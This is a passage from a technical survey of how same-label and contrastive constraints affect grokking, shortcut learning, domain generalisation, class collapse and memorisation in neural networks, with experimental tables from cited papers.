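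Howe concludes that the delay in grokking is the time a network takes to form the right structure. The results with random groups and magnitude bands are good evidence that imposing the wrong structure hinders generalisation. It is harder to say how much the right structure speeds up generalisation, because the contrastive term also made the weights larger.

### The size of the weights

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. With the true labels and a contrastive weight of 1, the median norm was about 121, whereas an ordinary network's norm settles near 45 once the network generalises. The contrastive term compares only the directions of vectors, so it does not limit their length. Howe found that its gradients make the weights grow.

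Large weights slow grokking down. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained networks on clock addition while holding the norm at a fixed multiple of the value at which they normally generalise. Sixteen runs at each setting gave these medians for a simple network without attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different input positions):

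| Norm, as a multiple of its usual value | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until the network generalised | 1,492 | 4,077 | 13,426 | 27,925 |

The delay grows roughly as e^(αρ), where ρ is the norm as a multiple of its usual value and α is about 7.5. For a one-layer attention network, which is closer to Howe's, α was about 15. Holding the norm 15% above its usual value raised the median delay from about 6,600 steps to 74,000. If training had stopped at 50,000 steps, this would have looked like a complete failure to generalise.

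*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) traces most of this effect to the size of the class scores under cross-entropy. When the scores are very large, the network assigns a probability close to 1 to its answers on the training examples, so the loss is close to zero and provides little gradient for further learning.

To separate the effect of the grouping from that of the norm, Howe recorded the norm during runs that grouped inputs by their true labels, then forced networks trained on cross-entropy alone to follow the same path. None of these 15 networks generalised within 50,000 epochs, whereas most of the runs with true-label grouping did. This is evidence that the right grouping helps at these norms, though the term was solving a problem it had caused by changing the norm. Work by Truong and colleagues suggests that the 15 networks may simply have needed much longer to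 train.

If the growing norm offsets the benefit of the grouping, then limiting the norm should reveal that benefit. Howe tried this in several ways, always with the true labels and a contrastive weight of 1:

| Method | Norm | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 121 | 8 of 10 | 1.25 times |
| Reduce the term's weight to zero by epoch 10,000 | 120 at its peak | 10 of 10 | 1.7 times |
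| Lower the term's weight whenever the norm is too high | 57 | 10 of 10 | 2.8 times |
| Follow the norm of an ordinary run | 56 | 10 of 10 | 6.6 times |
| Hold the norm at 45 | 45 | 10 of 10 | 8.6 times |

The fastest run with a fixed norm generalised after 850 epochs, 22 times sooner than the matching ordinary run. But the networks that showed these speed-ups had both the contrastive term and a limited norm, while the ordinary networks had neither. To see what the term contributes, we need to compare them with networks that have only the norm limit.

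The second study made that comparison. Its fastest method combined the swapped pairs with a fixed norm, and its median speed-up across five runs was 17 times. Cross-entropy with a fixed norm and no grouping was just as fast at its best setting, so the grouping added no speed in this comparison.

The grouping did make the choice of norm matter less. Each increase of 10 in the fixed norm multiplied the number of epochs needed by at least 31 with cross-entropy alone, but by only 1.22 with the contrastive term added. If both methods took 1,000 epochs at the best norm, a norm 10 higher would mean at least 31,000 epochs without the term and 1,220 with it.

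The factor of 31 agrees closely with Truong and colleagues' result for attention networks. If the usual norm is 45, an increase of 10 is 22%, and their formula gives e^(15.45 × 0.222), or about 31.

This tolerance is useful when nobody knows the best norm in advance, but ordinary tuning might achieve some of the same benefit. Truong and colleagues found that holding the norm below its usual value was no faster than using stronger weight decay. Howe also tested Grokfast, a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient. Adding it to ordinary training, without any grouping, made all five runs 1.2 to 2.3 times faster. Combining it with grouping by the true labels gave worse results. None of ten runs generalised at Grokfast's standard strength, and five did at a tenth of that strength.

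### Applying the term only at the start

The contrastive term helps most early in training. When Howe applied it only during the first 2,000 epochs, all ten runs generalised, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times. When Howe applied it throughout training, eight of ten runs generalised, with a median speed-up of 1.25 times. Applying it only during a later 2,000-epoch window gave a median speed-up of 2.1 times.

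A plausible explanation is that the term helps the network start forming useful features, and weight decay can bring the weight norm back down once the term is switched off. Runs that form these features before their weights grow too large generalise early, and Howe suggests that the others stall because their weights grow too large first. On a new task, however, someone would have to find out by trial and error when to switch the term off.

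### Pairs that need no labels

The swapped pairs were fast and reliable, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times. They require no labels, because forming them only takes knowing that the order of the two numbers doesn't change their sum.

A random 30% of the addition table contains about 420 of these swapped pairs, which is around 1% of the roughly 39,000 pairs of inputs that share an answer. If the term uses only partners within the training set, that 1% is enough to get the benefit. If it also uses partners from outside it, the result is less impressive, because the term then links about 30% of the test inputs to training inputs with the same answer.

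A simpler way to use this knowledge is to add the swapped pairs to the training data, with their answers. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) tried this with mixed results. With 5,000 training examples, the average number of steps before grokking fell from about 27,000 to 10,000 for addition, and from about 33,000 to 7,400 for multiplication. With 4,000 examples, the average rose from about 15,000 to 32,000 for addition, while for multiplication the network grokked only with the swapped pairs. The averages are imprecise, since the spread for ordinary addition with 5,000 examples was larger than the average.

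### Penalties with no grouping at all

Limiting the size of the hidden representations can also speed up grokking, without any information about which inputs belong together. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, add this penalty to cross-entropy:

penalty = (1/d) · (‖h‖ − √d)²

Here h is the hidden representation of one input, ‖h‖ is its length, and d is how many numbers it contains. The penalty is computed for each input separately. With d = 512, the target length is about 22.6, and a representation twice that long has a penalty of 1.

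These are the average times to generalise, here meaning a test accuracy above 90%:

| Network and task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, 97-hour addition | 15,540 epochs | 2,460 epochs |
| Transformer, 97-hour addition | 8,000 epochs | 5,200 epochs |
| Larger transformer, three-digit addition | 22,500 steps | 9,800 steps |

For the simple network, the baseline is strong weight decay. With weak weight decay alone, the network did not generalise within 100,000 epochs. The sixfold speed-up may be an overestimate, because another comparison in the same paper gives 6,167 epochs for the penalised network, which would make it only 2.5 times faster. In that comparison, a network with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers inside a network, took 8,000 epochs to generalise. Much of the benefit was therefore available without a new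 penalty.

Tiwari and colleagues describe their evidence about the cause as correlational. In the same runs, the penalty shortened the representations, spread them over more directions, made the solution flatter and helped the waves form earlier. The penalty did not help on ordinary text. In a small model trained on Shakespeare, the validation loss rose slightly, from 1.585 to 1.608.

Howe argues that controlling geometry is not enough, because the random groups used the same rescaled vectors as the true labels and still never generalised. I think this goes too far. The random groups also forced the network to memorise an arbitrary grouping, whereas a penalty on length does not, so the network can still find the waves. The two sets of results are compatible, because a penalty without any grouping can speed up generalisation even if a harmful grouping can outweigh that benefit.

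### Tasks without a delay

Howe found the same contrast between groupings for modular multiplication, and for networks with different depths and types of normalisation. The benefit is limited to tasks where a network memorises the training set before it generalises, because otherwise there is no delay to shorten.

Image classification is often like this. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on 1,000 MNIST digits in a setting where earlier work had reported grokking. Training and test accuracy rose together, even with larger starting weights than usual. Sakamoto and Sato did find that test accuracy rose later than training accuracy on the same digits, but only when they made the starting weights eight times larger.

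The later paper *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) draws on 466 grokking runs with clock arithmetic and MNIST. It reports that contrastive terms and norm limits changed the time of generalisation by a factor of up to about 100. That range combines the two kinds of intervention, so it does not show how much the choice of grouping matters for images.

If there is no delay to shorten, a constraint would have to improve final accuracy to be useful. Clock arithmetic is a poor test of whether it does, because an ordinary network eventually gets nearly every answer right. Final accuracy does vary on photographs, but same-label constraints have usually improved it only slightly.

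### When nobody knows the right features

In clock arithmetic, we can work out that a − b needs the same waves as a + b and that magnitude bands do not. Nobody has a comparable list of the features a good classifier should use for photographs of animals. Someone who grouped the photographs by a related property, such as habitat or body shape, could not tell in advance whether this would act like grouping by a − b or by magnitude band.

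Treating inputs as alike is safer when a known symmetry relates them. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after we flip or crop it, and a sum stays the same when we swap its terms. Contrastive training without labels relies on such symmetries.

Such training can produce clusters that match the classes, and Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, offer a partial explanation. They compare the label-free loss with a version that uses labels only to avoid pushing same-class images apart. For C classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most

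ln(1 + e²/(C − 1))

This is about 0.60 for ten classes and 0.007 for 1,000. With many classes, few of the images that the label-free loss pushes away from a given image share its class, so leaving those few out changes little.

However, the bound applies to any labelling with classes of the same size, including a random one, so it cannot explain why the clusters match the real classes. That must depend on something else, such as how the network processes images or the choice of alterations. The random groups on the clock show how much this choice can matter, since two terms with the same formula can have opposite effects.

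In principle, a network could also discover for itself which inputs are equivalent. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, study this with an artificial grammar. The grammar replaces one hidden symbol with a short sequence of symbols, then replaces each of those in the same way. The string it produces after L levels is visible. Each symbol has m possible replacements, which are called synonyms, and a learner has to find out which sequences are synonyms.

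Synonyms appear in the same surroundings, so a learner can identify them by predicting what occurs nearby. The procedure is:

1. For each short sequence, estimate how often each symbol appears in a neighbouring sequence.
2. Group the sequences whose estimates are similar.
3. Replace each sequence with the name of its group.
4. Repeat the procedure on the shorter string that results.

Korchinski and colleagues proved that this takes a number of examples proportional to v · m³, ignoring logarithmic factors, where v is the number of symbols at each level. Learning the hierarchy from class labels takes about m^L examples, where L is the number of levels. With m = v = 8 and L = 10, and ignoring constant factors, the first is about 4,000 examples and the second about a billion. A neural network trained to predict its own hidden representations showed the same advantage.

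This is encouraging for learning which parts of an input are interchangeable, though real photographs and text may not follow such a tidy grammar. The method recovers every hidden level except the top one, which is the class itself. Labels are still needed for that level because the strings don't show which of the highest-level sequences belong to the same class.

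## What happens when inputs with the same label are not alike?

Photographs labelled "cow" vary in breed, pose, distance and background, but a same-label constraint penalises a network for representing them differently. The features the network learns depend on what the photographs share. If most of the cows stand on grass, the network can lower the penalty for most pairs of photographs by detecting grass. It may also discard differences between cows that a later task needs. Some cows resemble none of the others in the training set, so the network may have to memorise them.

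### When most cows stand on grass

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A network that detects only the background is right on 90% of these images.

Suppose there are 100 photographs of each animal. The cows form 4,950 pairs:

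| Pair of cows | Number of pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both on grass | 4,005 | 80.9% |
| Both on sand | 45 | 0.9% |
| One on grass, one on sand | 900 | 18.2% |

An encoder that outputs +1 for grass and −1 for sand gives both cows the same representation in 82% of the pairs. Its squared-distance penalty is 0.73, compared with about 2 for an encoder that assigns +1 and −1 at random. If 95% of the cows stood on grass, the two representations would match in about 90% of the pairs.

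Both parts of the objective favour an encoder that detects the animal over one that detects only the background, because detecting the animal removes the penalty and allows a lower cross-entropy. But the network can do equally well on the training set, with no penalty and no errors, by detecting the background and memorising the 20 exceptions. It would then still call a new cow on a beach a camel.

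Average test accuracy hides this failure if the test photographs have the same mixture of backgrounds as the training photographs. Researchers therefore divide the test set into groups, such as cows on sand, and report the network's accuracy on its worst group. This worst-group accuracy is zero for a network that uses only the background.

The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the water birds appear over water and 95% of the land birds over land. Ordinary cross-entropy training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird type and background that the network classified worst. When Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues added a supervised contrastive loss that chose pairs by class alone, worst-group accuracy was 62.3%, so the added loss did not make the network rely less on the background.

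It did help on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 6% of the blond celebrities were men. It raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 61.5%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.4%.

### Choosing pairs that break the shortcut

Correct-N-Contrast keeps the contrastive loss but changes the pairs. The procedure is:

1. Train a network with cross-entropy, using strong weight decay or stopping early so that it does not memorise the exceptions.
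2. Record its prediction for every training image. This network relies on the shortcut, so its predictions are a rough guide to the background.
3. Train a second network. For each anchor, pull in images with the same label but a different recorded prediction, and push away images with a different label but the same prediction.
4. Combine this contrastive loss with cross-entropy in a weighted sum.

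If the anchor is a cow on grass, the method pulls it towards cows on sand and pushes it away from camels on grass. With one image of each kind and a temperature of 1, an encoder that outputs +1 for grass and −1 for sand has a loss of ln(1 + e²), or 2.13. An encoder that outputs +1 for cows and −1 for camels has a loss of ln(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13. If pairs were chosen by class alone, the grass-sand encoder would usually get 0.13 too, because the anchor would typically be compared with another cow on grass and a camel on sand.

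The table compares this method with two others. Just Train Twice also starts by training an ordinary network, but then trains a second network with the images that the first one misclassified repeated. Group DRO uses the true group of every training image and concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Just Train Twice | Correct-N-Contrast | Group DRO |
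|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% / 20.1% | 74.5% / 90.2% | 77.4% / 90.9% | 78.5% / 90.6% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% / 97.3% | 83.8% / 89.3% | 88.5% / 90.9% | 89.9% / 92.0% |
| CelebA | 47.7% / 94.9% | 81.5% / 88.1% | 88.8% / 89.9% | 88.9% / 93.9% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 58.6% / 92.1% | 69.3% / 91.1% | 68.9% / 81.7% | 69.8% / 89.0% |

Finding the exceptions and repeating them in training is enough to get most of the improvement. The contrastive loss adds another three to seven points on images. On text it adds nothing and lowers average accuracy by about ten points.

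Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to align the groups. Let D be the average distance between the representations of cows on grass and cows on sand. If the last layer can stretch a difference between representations by a factor of at most B, and the loss changes by at most C for each unit of change in the scores, then the average losses of the two groups differ by at most B · C · D. Therefore

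worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B · C · D + an error that shrinks as the groups grow

This bound limits only the gap, so both groups could still have a high loss. The measured distances also explain the results less well than another quantity, an estimate of how much information the representation carries about the background:

| How the method chose pairs on Waterbirds | Distance between groups | Information about background | Worst-group accuracy |
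|---|---|---|---|
| By class alone | 0.69 | 0.484 | 62.3% |
| Full method, but pushing away any image of another class | 0.62 | 0.160 | 82.2% |
| Full method, but pushing away any image with the same prediction | 0.67 | 0.016 | 86.1% |
| Full method | 0.60 | 0.002 | 88.5% |

Information about the background falls steadily as accuracy rises. The distance between the groups hardly changes, and ranking by distance gives a different order from ranking by accuracy. Accuracy apparently improved more because the network stopped representing the background than because the groups moved closer together.

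The method depends on a good guess at the shortcut. On the coloured digits, worst-group accuracy was 80.6% when the researchers supplied the true colours, but 53.2% when they replaced a quarter of the colours at random. The method also needs some group labels for validation, according to *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which still uses it as a baseline.

Choosing which inputs to pair cannot help if the training data contains no exceptions. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of output-only training fell from 64.9% on the usual Waterbirds to 46.4% on a version in which every training bird had the matching background. All water birds in that version share both the class and the background, so the labels provide no basis for preferring one over the other.

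When group labels are available for training, researchers can use them to constrain the representation directly. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does this and reports the highest worst-group accuracy among the methods it compares on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. It selects each method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, which also requires group labels.

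### Photographs of the same person

Another way to choose informative pairs is to use images of the same object. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, group photographs that share both a label and an identity, such as several pictures of one person wearing glasses. They add this penalty to cross-entropy:

penalty = average over the groups of the variance of f(x) within the group

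Here f(x) is the network's class score, so the constraint acts on the output instead of a hidden layer. The photographs in a group show the same face but differ in lighting, posture and image quality, so reducing the variance discourages the network from using lighting or quality.

In one experiment the task was to detect glasses, and the researchers lowered the image quality of the training photographs that showed them. In another it was to tell men from women, when most of the men in the training set wore glasses and most of the women did not. They tested each network on images with the same shortcut and on images with the shortcut reversed:

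| Task and test images | Error without the penalty | Error with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses, same shortcut | 2% | 13% |
| Glasses, reversed shortcut | 65% | 28% |
| Men and women, same shortcut | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Men and women, reversed shortcut | 38.5% | 24.1% |

The penalty makes the network worse on data like the training set, because the shortcut predicts the label there, so anyone who judged the penalty by an ordinary test set would reject it.

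In the task with men and women, only about 500 of the 16,982 training images were extra photographs of someone already in the set, so a few well-chosen groups were enough. Grouping all photographs by class label alone gave no improvement on the reversed test set. In most pairs of men from that training set, both men wear glasses, just as in most pairs of cow photographs, both cows stand on grass.

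The glasses experiment also compared the penalty with data augmentation alone. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen made copies of some photographs at different image qualities. Penalising differences between copies of the same photograph worked better than penalising differences between separate photographs of one person. Adding the copies to the training set without the penalty made no noticeable difference, because image quality still predicted the label.

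The penalty also helped when no shortcut had been deliberately added to the data. With about 290 photographs of only ten people, it reduced the test error in all five training sets the researchers tried, for example from 23.8% to 17.0%. In such a small sample, the people with glasses may happen to be outdoors more often, and comparing photographs of the same person counteracts such coincidences.

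### Why matching by class can fail

Domain generalisation aims to train a network on several domains, such as different hospitals, so that it does well on a new one. A popular approach is to make each class's representations follow the same distribution in every training domain. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) shows that a network can achieve this exactly and still fail on a new domain.

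In their example, an input has two numbers, x₁ = c + s and x₂ = s. The label is positive when c is at least zero, and s is a nuisance that depends on the domain. The values of c are spread evenly over these ranges:

| Domain | s | c, positive class | c, negative class | x₁, positive class | x₁, negative class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
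| Training domain 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New domain | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, the representation x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains, and a threshold at 1.5 classifies every training input correctly. In the new domain, only a quarter of the positive inputs have x₁ above 1.5, so accuracy falls to 62.5%. The representation x₁ − x₂, which equals c, gives 100% accuracy in all three domains, but its distribution differs between the training domains, so it fails the matching condition.

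A pairwise penalty would allow the correct rule but would not favour it. An encoder that outputs only whether x₁ exceeds 1.5 has zero penalty on the training data, and so does one that outputs only whether c is at least zero.

Mahajan and colleagues therefore propose matching inputs that come from the same object, such as one handwritten digit at two angles. The penalty is the distance between the representations of matched inputs from different domains. Where the true matches are unknown, their method estimates them:

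1. Match each input at random with inputs of the same class from other domains.
2. Train an encoder with a contrastive loss on these matches.
3. Every few epochs, replace each match with the nearest input of the same class from another domain.
4. Use the final matches in a penalty while training a classifier.

These are accuracies on new domains. In the artificial task, a simple feature and a more complicated one both predict the label in training, but only the more complicated one still predicts it in the new domain.

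| Task | Output-only | Random same-class matches | Estimated matches | True matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | 57.6% | 59.5% | not reported | 77.8% |
| Digits at two new angles, five angles in training | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Digits at two new angles, two angles in training | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Chest X-rays, RSNA collection | 55.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% | unknown |
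| Chest X-rays, CheXpert collection | 60.9% | 55.3% | 59.0% | unknown |

Matching by class alone usually helped a little, but its gain on the artificial task was well within the variation between runs. True matches helped far more in the two hardest settings. Similarly, in Howe's result on the 97-hour clock, the same contrastive formula had very different effects when the inputs were grouped differently.

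The X-ray results are less encouraging. The researchers had shifted all the training images without pneumonia downwards, so that a network could use the shift as a shortcut to the label. On the CheXpert images, random matching lowered accuracy by more than five points compared with output-only training, and estimated matching lowered it by about two. Adding pairs made from altered copies of each image raised accuracy on the RSNA images to 64.3%, but on CheXpert it only brought accuracy back to the level of output-only training.

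### Careful baselines

Many published gains on new domains disappear when output-only training is tuned as carefully as the methods it is compared with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed to make such comparisons fair (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). On seven image datasets, they held out each domain in turn and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

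Three of the eight rival methods are especially relevant here. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the representations across domains, and MMD matches them with the maximum mean discrepancy. C-DANN matches each class separately across domains, with the help of an adversarial network, so it is the closest to a same-label constraint. The table gives average accuracy on held-out domains for three ways of choosing the settings:

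| Method | Validation images from the training domains | Each training domain held out in turn | Validation images from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat output-only training by as much as one point. Output-only training also beat earlier published results. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, for example, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% previously. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the improvement to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

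The choice of validation images matters because images from the training domains contain the same shortcut. On coloured digits, every method scored about 52% when the researchers used such images to choose settings. When they used images from the new domain instead, C-DANN reached 62.0% and output-only training 58.5%. A constraint may therefore help against a shortcut, but researchers may not be able to tell how strong to make it without images from the new domain. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's results suggest the same, because their penalty raised the error on familiar data.

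DomainBed did not test a pairwise penalty or the supervised contrastive loss. Mahajan and colleagues compared their method with DomainBed's output-only result on PACS, using the same type of network. Random same-class matching scored 85.5%, slightly below the 85.7% for output-only training. Estimated matches scored 86.1%, and adding altered copies raised this to 87.5%.

More recently, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, that existing methods often fail to beat output-only training consistently. They argue that these methods aim for conditions that would be sufficient for generalisation but violate conditions that are necessary for it.

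On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% accuracy for output-only training, 83.5% for CORAL and 81.4% for MMD. *Fishr*, which matches gradients, reached 85.5%. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of two to four points on three datasets when the encoder stays fixed. When the encoder was also trained, the paper's method scored 95.0% on held-out photographs and output-only training scored 95.1%.

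The largest recent study covers inputs that combine video, sound, text and other signals. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements. One of these methods, SimMMDG, did better than that conclusion suggests. It applies a supervised contrastive loss to the part of the representation that the signals share, and it beat output-only training by one to five points in nine of ten average comparisons. It scored 63.4% against 59.8% on video and sound from kitchens, but 64.7% against 65.6% on sentiment analysis. SimMMDG also learns to translate between signals, so the contrastive loss may not account for all of the improvement.

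### Class collapse

Even without a shortcut, a same-label constraint can remove information. Hui and colleagues found that networks that clustered their training inputs more tightly did worse at learning finer classes later. In the extreme case, a network trained to tell animals from vehicles represents frogs and horses identically. Researchers call this class collapse, and it becomes a practical problem when it also happens with new inputs.

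Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, measured the loss of detail by training networks on broad classes, freezing them, and fitting a linear classifier for the finer classes. They compared the supervised contrastive loss with a label-free contrastive loss and with two methods of their own:

| Training on the broad classes | CIFAR-10, 2 broad and 10 fine classes | CIFAR-100, 20 and 100 | TinyImageNet, 67 and 200 |
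|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8% | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Label-free contrastive | 77.6% | 60.5% | 44.9% |
| Supervised contrastive with spreading | 77.1% | 58.7% | 45.8% |
| Spreading and an autoencoder | 79.1% | 65.0% | 49.6% |

The damage was greatest with only two broad classes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to collapse being easier to achieve with fewer classes. The collapse was not complete, however, because accuracy on the ten fine classes exceeded 20%, the most that complete collapse would allow.

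To spread out the points within a class, they add a second contrastive term:

loss = (1 − α) · supervised contrastive loss + α · spreading loss

spreading loss for i = −log [ exp(z_i·z_i′/τ) / Σ over same-label p of exp(z_i·z_p/τ) ]

Here z_i′ is the representation of an altered copy of image i. The spreading loss is low when an image is closer to its own copy than to other images with its label, so it directly opposes the supervised loss. For two classes, Chen and colleagues proved that, for a range of α starting at 2/3, splitting each class into two separate points gives a lower loss than either full collapse or an even spread. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, classes collapsed at low α, spread out at intermediate values and no longer formed distinct groups at high ones.

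It also matters which image goes where, so spreading the points is not enough. Suppose frogs occupy one cluster and horses another. If an encoder swaps half of the frogs with half of the horses, along with their altered copies, the loss stays the same, but a linear classifier can no longer separate the two animals. An ideal encoder could produce either arrangement, just as a lookup encoder can satisfy an ordinary same-label constraint.

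The method must therefore tie the representation to the content of the image. Training on altered copies of each image (data augmentation) helps, and removing it lowered performance by 35.4 points. Chen and colleagues also attach the output of an autoencoder, which has to retain visual detail because it compresses an image and then reconstructs it.

The details that a constraint discards can be useful against shortcuts, because a network has to represent a shortcut before anyone can find it by clustering the representations, even though the final classifier should ignore it. Chen and colleagues clustered the representations within each class to guess the hidden groups, then trained a new network with group DRO on those guesses. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% with groups from the supervised contrastive loss and 89.4% with groups from their own method. The gain on Waterbirds was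 only 1.8 points, and their method did slightly worse on images of skin lesions.

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* proves, in a simplified setting, that the smallest-weight minimum of the supervised contrastive loss does not distinguish subclasses on new data. Weight decay often helps a network to generalise, but because it favours small weights, it might also encourage the network to discard these distinctions. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports that networks transfer better to other tasks when the training settings keep more within-class variance.

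### Better accuracy, worse transfer

The same trade-off appears with losses that contain no explicit same-label constraint. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. They then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers for other image collections. Four of the objectives are in this table:

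| Training objective | ImageNet | Food | CIFAR-100 | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 72.7% | 75.2% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 62.0% | 71.3% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 39.8% | 56.3% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Cosine softmax is cross-entropy with the representations and the last layer's weights rescaled to a fixed length. It scored 0.9 points higher than ordinary cross-entropy on ImageNet but 23.6 points lower on car models. All the objectives that improved on cross-entropy also made the classes tighter relative to the distances between them, and Kornblith and colleagues think this explains both the gain and the loss.

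Pet breeds were the main exception. Most objectives did little harm there, and label smoothing helped. ImageNet's own classes include many dog breeds, so training on ImageNet already teaches the network to tell breeds apart. Car models differ in ways that ImageNet's labels mostly don't capture.

The damage was mostly in the last few layers, and earlier layers were very similar whatever the training objective. Most of the difference disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new task. Average accuracy over the eight tasks was then 86.2% for cross-entropy and 85.1% for cosine softmax. The loss of detail therefore matters most to someone who uses the last hidden representation without retraining, for example to search for similar images.

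### Rare examples

Some members of a class have so little in common with the rest that there may be no shared pattern to find. Feldman argues that a learner has to memorise such examples to be as accurate as possible. The argument treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species seen from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, which is what a long-tailed distribution means. It then goes as follows:

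1. A learner often cannot classify a subpopulation correctly until it has seen an example of it.
2. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n appear exactly once.
3. Fitting that one example improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation, which is worth about 1/n of the test data.
4. Other single examples come from subpopulations so rare that fitting them is almost useless, but one example is not enough to tell the two kinds apart.
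5. The learner therefore has to fit them all, useful or not.

For example, let n be 50,000, and suppose there are 1,000 subpopulations with frequency 1/n and 100,000 with frequency 0.01/n. About 368 of the more common kind will appear exactly once, as will about 990 of the rarer kind. Only the 368, or 27% of these single examples, are worth fitting. But a learner that fits none of them loses up to 0.74 percentage points of accuracy from those 368 subpopulations, while fitting the other 990 does not reduce its accuracy.

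Feldman's theorem states the general cost:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of single examples that the learner fails to fit)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 subpopulations in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With n = 50,000 examples, τ₁ is at least 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that fits none of these single examples loses about seven percentage points of accuracy.

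The argument even justifies fitting some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind and its label is more likely to be right than wrong, the learner does best to fit it. If many similar examples have a different label, the learner should trust them instead.

Feldman and Zhang looked for direct evidence by measuring influence. The influence of a training image on a test image is how much including the training image in the training set raises the chance that the network classifies the test image correctly. On ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which the network had substantially memorised the training image and that image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those depended strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked clearly alike.

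This supports Feldman's mechanism, though these test images are only 2.9% of the test set. Memorisation also played a much smaller role on MNIST, where digits of one class vary little. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets, and notes that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of features.

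A same-label constraint does not prevent a network from memorising rare examples, and some versions encourage it. Suppose 99 cows share one representation, and the representation of a cow of an unusual breed is at a distance of 10 from it. The squared-distance penalty, averaged over all pairs, is 2, and all of it comes from the 99 pairs that include the unusual cow. The penalty therefore pulls that cow's representation strongly towards the others, even if the network has to memorise the cow to move it.

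Whether it helps to train a network to represent a rare breed of cow like other cows depends on how the training affects other images of that breed. Feldman assumes that fitting one example improves predictions for its whole subpopulation. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, moving the internal representation of a mislabelled image also moved those of similar new images, which did harm. The same side effect would be useful if the image were of a rare but correctly labelled cow.

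This conflicts with protecting against wrong labels. The logarithmic penalty of Yi and colleagues and the MMD penalty are safer with wrong labels because they pull weakly on distant points, but they also pull weakly on a rare cow, which is distant too. Selecting only images whose labels agree with their neighbours' can likewise exclude rare examples. According to Feldman's argument, a method cannot reliably tell whether a single unusual example is rare or mislabelled.

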